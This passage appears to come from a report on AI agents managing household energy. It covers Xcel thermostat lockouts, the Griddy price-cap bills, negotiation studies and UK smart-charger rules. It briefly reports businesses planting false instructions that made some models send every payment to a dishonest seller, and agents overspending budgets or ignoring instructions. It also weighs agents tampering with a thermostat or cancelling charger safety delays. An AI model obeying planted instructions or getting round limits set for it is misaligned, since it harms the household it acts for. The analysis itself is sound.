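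Xcel Energy's contract terms may explain why customers could lose the override. Its *Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers*, filed with a regulator in 2019, distinguishes "voluntary events", which customers can leave at any time, from "mandatory events", which they can't. Xcel may call a mandatory event only during a Level 2 alert, when a supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected energy needs. Colorado's terms may have differed, and the press reports don't give the alert level. However, 9NEWS reports that Xcel did warn on its website that system emergencies could, on rare occasions, trigger events that customers couldn't override.

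Talarico said he had no idea this could happen. Emmett Romine, another Xcel vice president, replied that customers had joined the programme voluntarily and that brief discomfort helped everybody. Xcel has a reasonable case for emergency control, because the alternative may be rotating blackouts, which also stop fans, refrigerators and medical equipment. But the thermostats could replace only a small part of the lost supply. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) forecast that residential demand response would reduce load by about 32 megawatts that year, or 4% of Comanche 3's capacity.

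Some customers didn't know that the utility could control their cooling. Lisa Bledsoe thought her air conditioner had broken and paid $99 for a service call, but the technician found nothing wrong. She was not in AC Rewards, but about ten years earlier she had joined Saver's Switch, an older Xcel programme that turns air conditioners off and on. Another customer told Denver7 that he had never enrolled, yet his thermostat locked.

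An agent could make Bledsoe's mistake. A check that compares the setpoint with the room temperature, as recommended after the Nest fault, would raise an alarm during a utility event. The agent should have a list of the programmes the household has joined and look for an active event before it reports a fault.

### From the utility's request to the air conditioner

Utilities began demand response decades ago by switching air conditioners and water heaters directly. Around the turn of the century they moved towards "events", in which the utility specifies a result and other software decides how to achieve it, according to *Transforming demand response using OpenADR 3.0* (2024). A thermostat programme such as AC Rewards has five steps:

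1. The resident enrols. In Minnesota, this takes the login for the thermostat maker's account and the email address or phone number on the utility account, according to Xcel Energy's *Program FAQs*.
2. The utility calls an event with a start time and a duration. Its software sends the request to the thermostat makers, which control the devices through their own cloud services.
3. The thermostat responds by raising its setpoint or by cycling the air conditioner, for example 15 minutes off and 15 minutes on. In Colorado in 2020, events raised the setpoint by 4 °F (2.2 °C) for four or six hours, after two hours of extra cooling.
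4. A resident who is too hot opts out through the app or the thermostat, if the event allows it.
5. The utility estimates how much electricity the home would have used without the event, called the baseline, and subtracts what it did use. If the baseline is 3 kW and the home averages 1 kW for two hours, the reduction is 2 kW, or 4 kWh in total.

The baseline can be wrong because nobody can measure what would have happened without the event. If the utility bases it on the hours just before the event, the extra cooling in those hours will make the reduction look larger than it was. This error doesn't affect AC Rewards payments, which depend only on staying enrolled. Over the 15 events of 2020, the annual $25 payment came to $1.67 per event.

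### How OpenADR and Matter handle a refusal

OpenADR is an open standard for messages between a utility and the software that manages its customers' devices. *VEN Agent* documents how VOLTTRON, an open-source building-control platform, uses version 2.0b of the standard. VOLTTRON's agents are ordinary programs, not AI. Each event has a status, such as "far", "near" or "active". The event stays "unresponded" until software on the customer's side answers "optIn" or "optOut".

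According to VOLTTRON's *OpenADR VEN Agent*, VOLTTRON's command for sending this answer accepts the event by default. An AI agent that used the command without stating a choice would therefore accept the event. A policy check could refuse any answer that doesn't state the choice explicitly.

OpenADR 3, a simpler version that utilities can use alongside the old one, organises events into programmes. An event can specify which device or customer it applies to, when it applies, a limit such as a maximum power in kilowatts, and what the customer's software should report (Flex Wiki). Enrolment still happens outside the standard, according to the OpenADR Alliance's *Deep Dive in OpenADR 3.0*. A customer can send a refusal through OpenADR, but the contract determines whether the utility has to respect it.

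The Matter device standard covers the next step, from a home energy management system to the appliance. OpenADR or a similar standard handles messages from the grid, according to Matter.js, an open-source version of Matter whose documentation reproduces parts of the specification. The management system can send a request for a washing machine to pause, for example, or for a heat pump to use less power. The appliance reports how much adjustment it can currently accept, which limits what the system can request.

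Each request also carries a label for its purpose. "Grid" requests help the electricity network, while "local" requests serve the home, for example by using its own solar power. The resident's opt-out setting determines which ones the appliance must reject:

| Opt-out setting | Grid requests | Local requests |
|---|---|---|
| No opt-out | Can accept | Can accept |
| Local opt-out | Can accept | Must reject |
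| Grid opt-out | Must reject | Can accept |
| Full opt-out | Must reject | Must reject |

This rule is stronger than an OpenADR refusal because Matter.js requires the appliance itself to reject the request. But the management system labels the requests, so an appliance set to "grid opt-out" could accept a grid request wrongly labelled "local". The rule also covers only requests sent through Matter, so it would not have helped in Colorado if the lock came through the thermostat maker's cloud.

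### How often people override, and what programmes promise

The most detailed figures on overrides in AC Rewards come from its 2020 season, when Xcel hired the consultancy Guidehouse to survey participants after three events. On average, 20% said they had opted out. Among those who knew about the event, 44% said they had, which implies that fewer than half of the participants knew. Many of those who knew had found out from the thermostat or because the house got warmer.

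If many households used agents, overrides might become more common, because an agent could read every event notice. They might not reach 44%, because people who felt too hot were more likely both to notice the event and to opt out. But if overrides increased sharply, utilities would get less of their planned reduction and might rely more on mandatory events.

Reports of discomfort on a hot day are also weak evidence that the utility caused it. Guidehouse sent the same kind of survey on a day without an event, and nearly half of respondents still reported a change in comfort. Guidehouse advised Xcel to check indoor temperatures during events and consider a temperature threshold. The Minnesota terms set no maximum indoor temperature.

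Current advertising promises customers more control than those terms give them. As of August 2026, Xcel Energy's enrolment page for AC Rewards told customers they could "opt out of any event, any time". Google tells Nest owners who join through its own service that they "will always remain in control". Xcel may have dropped mandatory events since 2022, but neither statement mentions emergencies. Colorado Springs Utilities is more open about this, asking customers it enrols to accept "brief, small" adjustments on days of high demand or in a system emergency.

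Xcel used AC Rewards again during a heatwave on 7 August 2025 and warned of possible rotating blackouts. In its announcement, Xcel Energy (2025) didn't say whether customers could override the adjustments or give newer figures on how many tried. The question is likely to come up again, because *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Xcel recently projected a shortage of generating capacity and plans to use demand response to help cover it. An agent that reads only the enrolment page would tell a resident that opting out always works. Before relying on this, the household should ask the utility whether any events are still mandatory.

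### What an agent may accept, refuse or reverse

Accepting an event in a programme like AC Rewards takes no action, because the thermostat responds by itself. Other decisions need the following permissions:

| Action | Permission | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Read event notices and room temperatures | Read | The agent may miss an event that comes without notice |
| Opt out of one event, before or after it starts | Operate | Frequent opt-outs can get the household removed |
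| Set an appliance to reject all grid requests | Configure | The setting stays after the agent disconnects |
| Join or leave the programme | Contract | Leaving early can cost the joining payment |

In 2019, Xcel told South Dakota's regulator that it would take back a $75 credit from customers who left the programme within 12 months (*Data Request No. 1-24*). An agent that has the thermostat login and knows the email address on the utility account has the information Xcel asks for at enrolment, so it might be able to join a programme even if nobody meant to give it permission to agree to contracts.

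An agent that keeps restoring its own thermostat setting after a resident changes it can do the same during a utility event and accidentally opt the home out. Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) confirms that the company tracks opt-outs and can remove customers who opt out too often. The agent should therefore find out why the setpoint changed before correcting it.

During a lockout, an agent might try to restore the cooling another way, such as by disconnecting the thermostat from the internet. The Minnesota terms forbid tampering, and Xcel can charge for its investigation and reclaim at least a year of credits. The terms also require customers to make a reasonable attempt to "restrict access by others" to the thermostat. That clause predates AI agents, so it is unclear whether connecting an agent to the thermostat would violate it.

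To decide well, the agent needs to know when the event starts, how long it lasts, how large it is and whether the household can refuse it. It also needs to know who is at home and the temperature in the room they are using, because a thermostat in a cool hallway doesn't measure the heat in an upstairs bedroom. It doesn't need anyone's diagnosis, because a limit such as "keep this bedroom at or below 25 °C" is enough and reveals less.

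### Five dollars or a cool bedroom

Suppose a utility offers $5 for reducing electricity use between 17:00 and 19:00 on a hot day. One resident has multiple sclerosis, which heat can make worse, and her doctor has advised her to keep her bedroom at or below 25 °C. The air conditioner normally holds it at 24 °C. Taking part would raise the setpoint by 2.2 °C, to 26.2 °C. According to the agent's records, the bedroom warms by 1.5 °C an hour without cooling.

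The bedroom would pass the resident's limit of 25 °C at 17:40 and reach 26.2 °C at about 18:28, when the air conditioner would start again and hold it there. By 19:00, the room would have been above the limit for 80 minutes and would still need time to cool down.

An agent that treats discomfort as a cost could easily accept a $5 payment for the event. The heat would exceed the limit by about 1.1 degree-hours (degrees above the limit multiplied by hours). At $2 per degree-hour, the discomfort costs about $2.20, so the event appears profitable. At $10 per degree-hour, the agent would refuse $5 but still accept $20, and a utility may offer the most on the hottest days, when the resident is in the most danger. The medical limit should therefore be a fixed rule that no payment can override.

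With that rule, the agent can compare its options:

| Response | Bedroom at 19:00 | Payment | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 26.2 °C | $5 | Breaks the medical limit |
| Cool to 22 °C first, then accept | 25.0 °C | $5 | Leaves no margin and needs advance notice |
| Accept, but cancel at 24.5 °C | About 24 °C | Depends on the programme | Fails if the utility blocks the override |
| Refuse | 24 °C | None | Fails if the event is mandatory |
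| Keep cooling and pause the car charger | 24 °C | $5, if any reduction in the home counts | The car needs enough charge for its next trip |

If the car is charging and the programme allows it, pausing the charger is the best choice, because pausing a 7 kW charger can reduce electricity demand more than turning off most home air conditioners. If the programme controls only the air conditioner, the agent should refuse.

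The household also needs protection if the agent is offline, because an event goes ahead unless somebody opts out. An automation on the hub could cancel the event whenever the bedroom reaches 24.5 °C. It should use a separate sensor in that room and alert somebody if the temperature keeps rising.

None of this would restore the air conditioning during a mandatory event, and because customers got no notice in August 2022, they could not have cooled the room in advance. The Minnesota terms contain no medical exemption. Colorado lets customers with a medical certificate delay disconnection for 90 days, but only if the reason is an unpaid bill, according to Empower Our Future (2025). Denver7 reports that Xcel gives customers who depend on electricity for medical needs 72 hours' notice of planned shutoffs during extreme wildfire conditions, but this doesn't cover thermostat events, which are not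 shutoffs.

The safest choice for this household is not to enrol the air conditioner and to deny the agent permission to enrol it. If the household has already enrolled, it could put a separate window unit in the bedroom. The Minnesota programme excludes window units, so Xcel could not switch one off through AC Rewards.

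## Choosing an electricity tariff: Griddy's customers in February 2021

During a winter storm in February 2021, thousands of Texas households that bought electricity from Griddy Energy ran up charges of around $1,000 or more in less than a week. Griddy sold electricity at the wholesale price (the price retailers pay on the market) plus $9.99 a month. The customers chose this tariff themselves, but an AI agent with permission to sign contracts and an instruction to find the cheapest electricity could easily have made the same choice.

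### When the price reached its cap

The storm froze power plants and gas pipelines just as demand for heating rose sharply. On 15 February, the state's Public Utility Commission ordered the wholesale price raised to its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, hoping generators would produce more. The average wholesale price was $35, according to The Texas Tribune's *Griddy Energy customers may be off the hook for exorbitant energy bills* (2021). The price stayed at the cap until 19 February (Insurance Journal, 2021).

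A megawatt-hour is 1,000 kWh, so the cap equals $9 per kWh. A household that used 40 kWh a day would have paid 40 × $9 = $360 a day for energy, compared with $1.40 at the average price. Four days at the cap would have cost $1,440.

Most Texans had fixed rates and did not pay these prices directly. Griddy had about 29,000 customers, and The Texas Tribune reports from court documents that it charged them $29 million for the storm. The Texas Attorney General said about 24,000 former customers still owed $29.1 million. If so, the total charges must have been higher than the Tribune's figure, because Griddy had already taken money from many customers' accounts. The bankruptcy judge put the average storm bill at about $1,100, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

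A few customers reported owing more than $15,000. One woman alleged in a lawsuit that Griddy charged her over $9,000 for the week, when she normally paid $200 to $500 a month (The Texas Tribune's *Griddy customers moved to other electricity providers after ERCOT boots it*, 2021). Automatic payment made matters worse for some customers. Griddy charged all but $700 of Brenda Baskett's $7,300 bill to her credit card. An automatic payment of $1,346.17 for the first two weeks of February overdrew another customer's bank account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More misery for some after Texas blackouts* (2021).

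Griddy blamed the grid operator, ERCOT, for keeping the price at the cap too long (S&P Global, 2021). An independent market monitor agreed that ERCOT should have lowered it 32 hours earlier. For the household using 40 kWh a day, those 32 hours cost $480, about a third of the $1,440. The tariff would have been ruinous for some customers even without the error.

### Who got their money back

ERCOT removed Griddy from the market for failing to pay its bills, and Griddy said its customers began moving to a provider of last resort on 26 February. Texas sued the company for deceptive trade practices on 28 February, and Griddy filed for bankruptcy on 15 March.

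On 7 July, a judge approved a settlement that cancelled what former customers still owed Griddy unless they opted out (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, *Order (A) Approving and Authorizing Debtor to Enter into Settlement Agreement*, 2021). Those who had already paid for electricity used between 13 and 19 February had to file a claim by a deadline to seek a refund. A claim against a bankrupt company may recover only part of the money, so customers whose payments had gone through automatically were worse off than those who still owed the same amount.

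Griddy admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement bars it from collecting payments without clearly disclosing that prices may rise to the cap in severe weather. Texas banned wholesale-indexed tariffs for households later that year.

### Right on average and still ruinous

Suppose an agent compares Griddy with a fixed tariff of 7 cents per kWh, an illustrative figure that leaves out delivery charges. At 40 kWh a day, the household uses 14,600 kWh a year:

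- The fixed tariff costs 14,600 × $0.07 = $1,022.
- Griddy costs 14,600 × $0.035 + 12 × $9.99 = $631 in a year with average prices.

Griddy saves $391 a year, so four days at the cap cost more than three and a half years of savings. If such a storm comes once in ten years, it adds about $143 a year to the average cost, and Griddy is still $248 a year cheaper. An agent that minimises average cost would choose Griddy even if it estimated the risk of a storm correctly.

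But the household has to pay the $1,440 all at once. If it has only $1,000 in the bank, a saving spread over ten years won't help it pay the bill.

The calculation also assumes that the household uses the same amount of electricity every day. Prices rise in a freeze because everyone needs heating, so an electrically heated home uses the most electricity when it costs the most. An agent that multiplies average use by average price will therefore underestimate the bill. At 100 kWh a day, four days at the cap cost $3,600, or about nine years of savings.

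Past prices would have given little warning. They had reached the cap in August 2019, but only for short periods, and Griddy's co-founder Gregory Craig said the company's model worked then. Customers reasoned similarly. One Texan told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, "We're saving all this money, let's just go with it."

The cap was public, so an agent could have calculated the worst case without predicting the storm. It would multiply the highest price the tariff allows by the household's use over several very cold days. At $9 per kWh, a household using 100 kWh a day would owe $4,500 after five days. A household that can't afford that bill should reject the tariff, even if its average price is low.

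### What an agent needs to switch supplier

| What the agent needs | Purpose | Permission | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter data, ideally hourly or finer | Estimate the bill on each tariff | Read | Shows when the house is empty |
| Name, address and meter number | Get a firm quote and identify the account | Read | Enough, with some suppliers, to start a switch |
| Authority to sign | Accept the new supplier's terms | Contract | The household is bound by terms nobody read |
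| A card or direct debit | Pay the bills | Contract | The supplier can take far more than expected |

An agent needs only the meter data and a list of offers to compare tariffs. To bargain, it also needs to know which terms it may propose, the highest price the household will accept, and whether the supplier can treat the agent's messages as binding.

The household could let the agent do everything except sign a contract. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) compared assistants that could act with ones that could only advise, using a simulated car rental market where renters could avoid an extra charge by cancelling it online before a deadline. Simulated renters cancelled in time in 36% of rentals without help, 97% with an assistant that could cancel for them, and 93% with one that could only advise and remind them. The renters were language models that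 readily followed a plan, so real people might ignore more of the advice. Still, switching supplier once or twice a year takes a resident a few minutes, and it never has to happen overnight.

People seem to prefer this arrangement. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that represented their views on home energy. At first, all of them wanted an agent that advised them and acted only with explicit permission. Some distrusted the idea of an agent from an energy supplier. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well, but when Fell compared the agents' answers with the participants' own, the match was mixed and the agents' answers were more decisive. An agent should therefore ask how much the household could afford to lose in a week instead of inferring it from a profile.

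### Testing financial limits against the Griddy case

A household might set several limits before giving an agent contract permission. The table applies them to the home using 40 kWh a day.

| Limit | Effect in February 2021 |
|---|---|
| Alarm when a day's electricity costs more than $20 | Goes off after about 80 minutes at the cap, but the price stays the same |
| No tariff that could cost more than $20 on a normal day | Rejects Griddy before signing, because the worst case is $360 |
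| No exit fees | Little help, because many other retailers had stopped accepting customers |
| 14-day cooling-off period | Expired for anyone who had joined earlier, and doesn't cancel charges for electricity already used |
| Automatic payments of no more than $200 a month | Protects the bank account, but the household still owes the rest |

Griddy urged all its customers to leave as prices soared, so they were not trapped by an exit fee. Electricity Forum's *Electricity retailer Griddy's unusual plea to Texas customers* reports that many retailers had paused enrolment. The right to leave a tariff gives customers little protection if they all need to use it in the same week.

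The daily alarm is useful if the household can still reduce its consumption. Charging a car with 42 kWh would have cost $378 at the price cap, so the agent should stop the charger immediately. But the $20 limit buys only 2.2 kWh at that price, enough for a refrigerator and some lights. An agent that treated the limit as absolute would turn off the heating during a deadly freeze. The minimum temperature has to take priority over the spending limit, so the limit can't guarantee a maximum bill.

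Only the check before signing would have prevented the loss. It allows a maximum price of 50 cents per kWh if the household plans for 40 kWh a day, or 20 cents if it plans for 100 kWh. The check would exclude some dynamic tariffs that save money for people with flexible car charging. A household with more savings could set a higher limit, or choose a dynamic tariff whose contract caps the price.

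The payment limit is a good second safeguard, especially since the settlement treated unpaid bills more generously than paid ones. The household's bank or card provider should enforce it, because an agent might lose or ignore a spending instruction, as Summer Yue's agent did with an instruction about her emails.

### Britain's automatic switching services

British households gave software permission to change their energy contracts before language models could act as agents. Services such as Flipper and Look After My Bills asked customers once for authority to switch their energy supplier, then regularly searched the market and moved them to cheaper deals. Customers received notice of each switch, could object to it, and had a 14-day cooling-off period. Flipper charged its members a fee, while Look After My Bills earned commission from suppliers, which gave it a reason to favour suppliers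 that paid.

These services depended on cheaper deals being available. In the second half of 2021, wholesale gas prices rose so sharply that suppliers withdrew their cheap tariffs. Because the regulator capped prices on standard tariffs, most households then paid least by not switching, and automatic switching largely stopped.

Nearly 30 suppliers failed between mid-2021 and mid-2022, affecting about 4 million households. Many had sold cheap fixed deals without buying enough energy in advance to honour them. The regulator, Ofgem, kept the supply running and protected customers' credit balances, but people who lost a cheap fixed deal usually moved to a more expensive tariff.

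A fixed price would have protected a Griddy customer, but British customers lost their fixed prices when their suppliers failed. An agent that ranks suppliers by price alone will tend to choose those taking the greatest risks. An agent would find it hard to judge a private company's finances, so a household could instead limit how much credit it builds up with any supplier. Ofgem advised customers of a failed supplier to take a meter reading and wait for the new supplier to contact them before switching. An agent that switched as soon as the supplier failed would have gone against this advice.

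### Australia's law on acting for consumers

Australia has created a more formal way to grant this authority. Its Consumer Data Right lets people share their data with accredited firms, and has covered energy data since late 2022. In 2024, parliament extended the scheme to "action initiation", which allows an accredited firm to give instructions on a consumer's behalf, for example to open an account or change a plan. The consumer must consent, and the firm must act efficiently, honestly and fairly. A company that receives a valid instruction can't treat it worse than one that came directly from the consumer.

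The power applies to a sector only after a minister declares which actions it covers, and detailed rules must then follow. By late 2025, the government had declared no actions for energy, so an accredited firm could read a household's meter data under the scheme but could not use the new power to switch the household's electricity plan. Anyone building an agent for Australian homes should check whether this has changed.

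The law would provide a way to prove that an agent has permission, and it would give the household a regulated firm to hold responsible. It would not have made Griddy's tariff safer, because a household can validly consent to a bad contract.

### Agents that bargain

An agent allowed to bargain could ask for better terms than those advertised. Experiments so far have used products other than electricity, and they suggest that the agent would need strict limits.

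In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain with each other over cars, electronics and property. Each model played both buyer and seller. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. Talks could last up to 30 rounds.

The buyers had instructions to reject any deal above their budget, but all nine models sometimes accepted one, at rates from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. They overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so the households with the least money would face the greatest risk. A payment limit outside the model would stop these purchases.

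Some buyers with generous budgets revealed them when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. Buyers with more to spend also won smaller discounts, though this is partly because an agent with a small budget can only complete a deal at a low price. It still seems safer to give the agent a target price and keep the true maximum in a separate program that checks the final offer.

Weaker models got worse terms. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, three weaker models paid 1–2% more as buyers than DeepSeek-R1 did. As sellers, the same weaker models earned 7–14% less. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect the property deals. Discounts depended more on the seller's model than on the buyer's, which suggests that a household couldn't fully make up for a supplier's strong agent by paying for a better agent of its own.

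Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap in a market with real goods. In December 2025, Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel versions of the market, Claude Opus 4.5 represented some people and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented others. Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

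The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was balanced, compared with 4.05 for deals made by Opus. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to the prices. Unlike these participants, a household choosing a tariff can compare any negotiated price with published ones.

### Choosing among offers

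*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents choose among several sellers in a market simulated by Microsoft. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for a restaurant or contractor among 300 businesses, which also had agents. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search returned the three best matches.

The agents did much worse with an ordinary search. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60–100% of cases and almost never accepted the third. A supplier could therefore win such customers by answering quickly instead of offering a good price. Some businesses also planted false claims or instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of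 these, while GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business.

All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may wait to compare more offers. A household choosing a tariff doesn't need to rely on this, because ordinary code can collect offers until a deadline, calculate the normal and worst-case bill for each from the meter data, and give the agent only those that pass the limits.

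Sellers would also adapt to agents. In Huang and Xiao's car rental market, assistants that could cancel the extra charge initially saved their users $13.70 per day. After six sellers, also run by language models, adjusted their prices and fees, the saving fell to $8.70. People without assistants paid about the same as before. When a seller accepted cancellations only by phone, assisted renters cancelled in time in 13% of cases. An energy supplier could impose the same restriction, so a household's agent should check before signing that the household can cancel online.

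An agent that identifies itself as AI might get worse offers. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as human offered an average of 3.3 points to opponents labelled as human and 2.4 to those labelled as AI agents. The effect was similar when the label said a person had delegated the task to AI. A supplier's software might not have this bias, but hiding the agent's identity would be a poor solution if the contract depends on who had authority to sign it.

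### Do electricity suppliers bargain today?

No electricity supplier is publicly known to negotiate tariffs with household AI agents. Suppliers normally publish a list of contracts, and the customer or their agent can choose one. *Consumer empowerment* (2026) describes, for example, how the Belgian supplier Luminus offers households in Flanders fixed and variable prices with different contract lengths.

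The closest example is a prototype by the Vienna scheduling group, described in *Conversational Demand Response* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and colleagues, 2026). It connected a household's agent to one working for an aggregator, a company that combines many homes' flexible electricity use and sells it to the grid. In a simulation, the aggregator asked for 3 kW between 17:00 and 19:00 and stated the payment. The household's agent used an optimiser to check whether the battery could deliver this and what it would cost, then explained the offer to the resident. It committed the battery only after the resident approved.

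The resident could ask questions, request another schedule or refuse, but the aggregator set the payment. Each exchange took less than 12 seconds of computing time, which is fast enough to ask a person first. The aggregator's agent could update a household's preferences by itself, but had to refer any contract change to somebody else.

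## Many homes acting at once: Britain's rules for car chargers

An agent can save its household money by charging the car at the cheapest time of night, but if a million agents choose the same minute, the grid has to supply several extra gigawatts almost at once. The UK government made rules to limit this problem in Britain before AI agents could control chargers. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* were made in December 2021.

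The regulations cover chargers sold since 30 June 2022 for private use at homes and workplaces in Great Britain. They exclude public chargers, rapid chargers of 50 kW or more, and charging cables that can't communicate. The duties apply to the seller, so a household doesn't break the law by changing its charger's settings. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the rules.

### What a charger has to do

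A new charger must come with default charging hours outside peak times, which are 8:00 to 11:00 and 16:00 to 22:00 on weekdays. A car plugged in at 18:00 on a weekday will therefore normally wait until 22:00 or later to charge. On first use, the owner can accept the default hours, change them or remove them. Chargers sold with a demand response agreement can follow that agreement instead.

If a manufacturer sets all its chargers to start at the same off-peak hour, such as midnight, and most owners accept the default, their cars will start charging together. The regulations therefore also require a random delay. Each time charging is about to start, or the power is about to rise or fall, the charger waits for a random period of up to 10 minutes, set to the nearest second. It must also support delays of up to 30 minutes, and the maximum must be adjustable over a network.

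The delay does not apply in three situations:

- The owner or another user has cancelled it.
- The charger's operation already includes an equivalent random delay.
- Somebody other than the user is directly controlling the charger over a network to help the electricity system.

The last exception is necessary because a charger that waits ten minutes can't help with a sudden shortage. But it removes the delay when one company may be sending commands to thousands of homes, so that company has to stagger the commands itself.

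The owner must be able to override the default hours, the random delay and any demand response, but the charger must block an override that could endanger somebody's health or safety. The rules don't cover thermostats, but a lockout like the one in Colorado would conflict with them if it affected a car charger.

An agent that uses the owner's account may also be able to cancel the delay, and it could have a reason to. Suppose electricity costs 10p per kWh for six hours and 30p afterwards, and the car needs all six hours at 7 kW. An average delay of five minutes pushes about 0.6 kWh into the expensive period and adds 12p to the bill. An agent told to minimise the cost might cancel the delay every night to save that 12p. Only the household should be able to cancel the delay, and the agent's developer could leave that control out of the agent's tools.

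Two other rules help when no one is supervising the charging. A charger that loses its network connection must still be able to charge a car. It must also measure the electricity it delivers, to within 10%, and let the owner see the figures for each session over the past year. If an agent reports that it added 42 kWh overnight, the charger should show between about 38 and 46 kWh, and a reading of zero would show that the charge had failed.

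The security rules require unique passwords, encrypted messages and checks that software updates are genuine. If a charger detects an unauthorised change to its software, it must notify the owner and not use the network for anything else. Chargers must also log attempts to break in. These measures make it harder to hijack a charger, but they would not stop a harmful command from an agent with a valid login. The charger must check that incoming data has the right type and format, but a command such as "start at 00:30" would pass that check even if a million homes received it.

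### Seven gigawatts in a moment

One million chargers of 7 kW draw 7 gigawatts (GW) together. If they all started at the same instant, power stations could not increase their output fast enough. The missing energy would come from the rotation of their turbines and generators, which would slow down. The grid frequency, normally 50 hertz (Hz) in Britain, would fall with their speed.

A standard formula gives the initial speed of the fall:

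df/dt = −(f₀ × ΔP) / (2 × E)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power, and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines, known as the grid's inertia. With an illustrative E of 120 gigawatt-seconds, a sudden shortage of 7 GW makes the frequency fall at 50 × 7 / 240, or about 1.5 Hz per second. In less than a second it would reach 48.8 Hz, the level at which automatic relays in Britain start disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid. This happened in August 2019, when the loss of about 1.9 GW of generation led to power cuts for roughly a million customers.

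With delays spread evenly over 600 seconds, about 1,667 chargers start each second and add 11.7 megawatts (MW) of load. Even if no power station responded for ten seconds, the frequency would fall by only about 0.12 Hz, and reserves normally respond sooner. With delays of up to 1,800 seconds, the load would rise by 3.9 MW each second.

Even without a delay, demand would take several seconds to rise, because chargers' clocks differ and cars take several seconds to reach full power. But a rise of 7 GW over ten seconds is still 60 times as steep as the same rise over ten minutes.

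The delay doesn't reduce the final load. If a million cars each need six hours of charging and start over a ten-minute period, they all charge together for 5 hours and 50 minutes, and the grid must still supply 7 GW. The delay does little to protect local equipment either. Eighty chargers in one neighbourhood draw 560 kW, enough to overload a 500 kW transformer whether they start together or over ten minutes.

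Lowering the peak requires spreading charging over the whole night. If each car needs two hours of charging, a million cars use 14 gigawatt-hours. Spread evenly over eight hours, their demand is 1.75 GW instead of 7 GW. Someone has to coordinate the start times or give households a reason to choose different ones.

### When agents choose the same hour

Agents could make this harder. Drivers who plug in and set timers themselves get home at different times, care about prices to different degrees and sometimes forget. Agents remove much of this variety because they check prices every night.

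In the scheduling tests described earlier, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash always found the cheapest schedule on ordinary days. Both models would therefore give homes with similar cars and deadlines the same start time, usually on the hour or half hour, when the price changes. Llama-3.3-70B made frequent errors, which would have spread the load. Better models may synchronise homes more, even if the homes use competing products.

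Shared defaults can have the same effect. In the Oregon State experiment, most models typically left the car charger at its default rate. If a developer changes an agent's standard instructions, the behaviour of every home that uses the agent could change on the same night.

These tests measured the choices of individual agents in simulated homes. The effect on a national grid is inferred from them, and its size depends on how many homes use agents, which tariffs they have and how much their needs differ. Field evidence does show that households respond together to a shared event. After England's World Cup semi-final in 1990, British demand jumped by about 2.8 GW as viewers switched on kettles and lights. Grid operators can prepare for such surges because they know the television schedule. They could also use published prices to predict the choices of many agents, if they knew how many were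 responding.

A mass response could also move the problem to another hour. If thousands of agents choose 02:00 on Monday, traders may expect the same demand on Tuesday and bid up the price for that hour. The agents would then all move to 03:00. Whether this shifting stops depends on how quickly traders adjust and how strongly the agents respond. The scheduling tests didn't examine this.

Agents can avoid much of this by accepting a slightly worse price. For the £4.20 car charge in an earlier example, picking at random among all the slots within 5% of the lowest cost would add at most 21p. The saving from smart charging would barely change, and on nights when many hours have similar prices, the load would spread over all of them. On a night with one very cheap hour, this would hardly help. Ordinary code should make the random choice, because language models asked for a random number tend to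 favour certain numbers.

Outages can also synchronise homes. If a popular agent's cloud service fails at midnight and returns at 03:00, every waiting agent may send its commands at once. The charger's random delay would still make the rise in demand more gradual, which is a good reason to build the delay into the charger instead of relying on each agent. Most heat pumps and water heaters in British homes are not yet legally required to have such a delay.

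### Hijacked appliances

An attacker could cause the same sudden change on purpose. *BlackIoT*, a 2018 paper by Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and H. Vincent Poor, simulated attacks that switch many high-power appliances at the same time. Besides disturbing the frequency, a sudden rise in demand can overload a power line. Protective equipment then disconnects the line, and its power flows through other lines, which may overload in turn. In a simulation based on Poland's grid in 2008, a 1% rise in demand started a cascade that cut off 86% of the load. The paper estimated that an attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners to cause that rise.

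Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied in 2019 with *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated a large North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points and modelled its protective equipment in more detail. The attacks could still split the grid into separate parts or force it to disconnect some customers, but in most cases the protections prevented a complete blackout.

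The reply is the better guide to the risk of a national blackout, since real grids have these protections. It is less reassuring for individual households, because controlled disconnection saves the grid by cutting power to some customers, who may include people who depend on oxygen machines.

*Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids under COVID-19 Low-Inertia Conditions* (2022) examines how the risk changes when demand is low and fewer heavy generators are running. Fewer generators means less stored energy, and in the frequency formula, halving the stored energy E doubles the speed at which frequency falls. An attacker would therefore need fewer appliances on a windy, sunny day with little demand, unless the operator adds other fast reserves.

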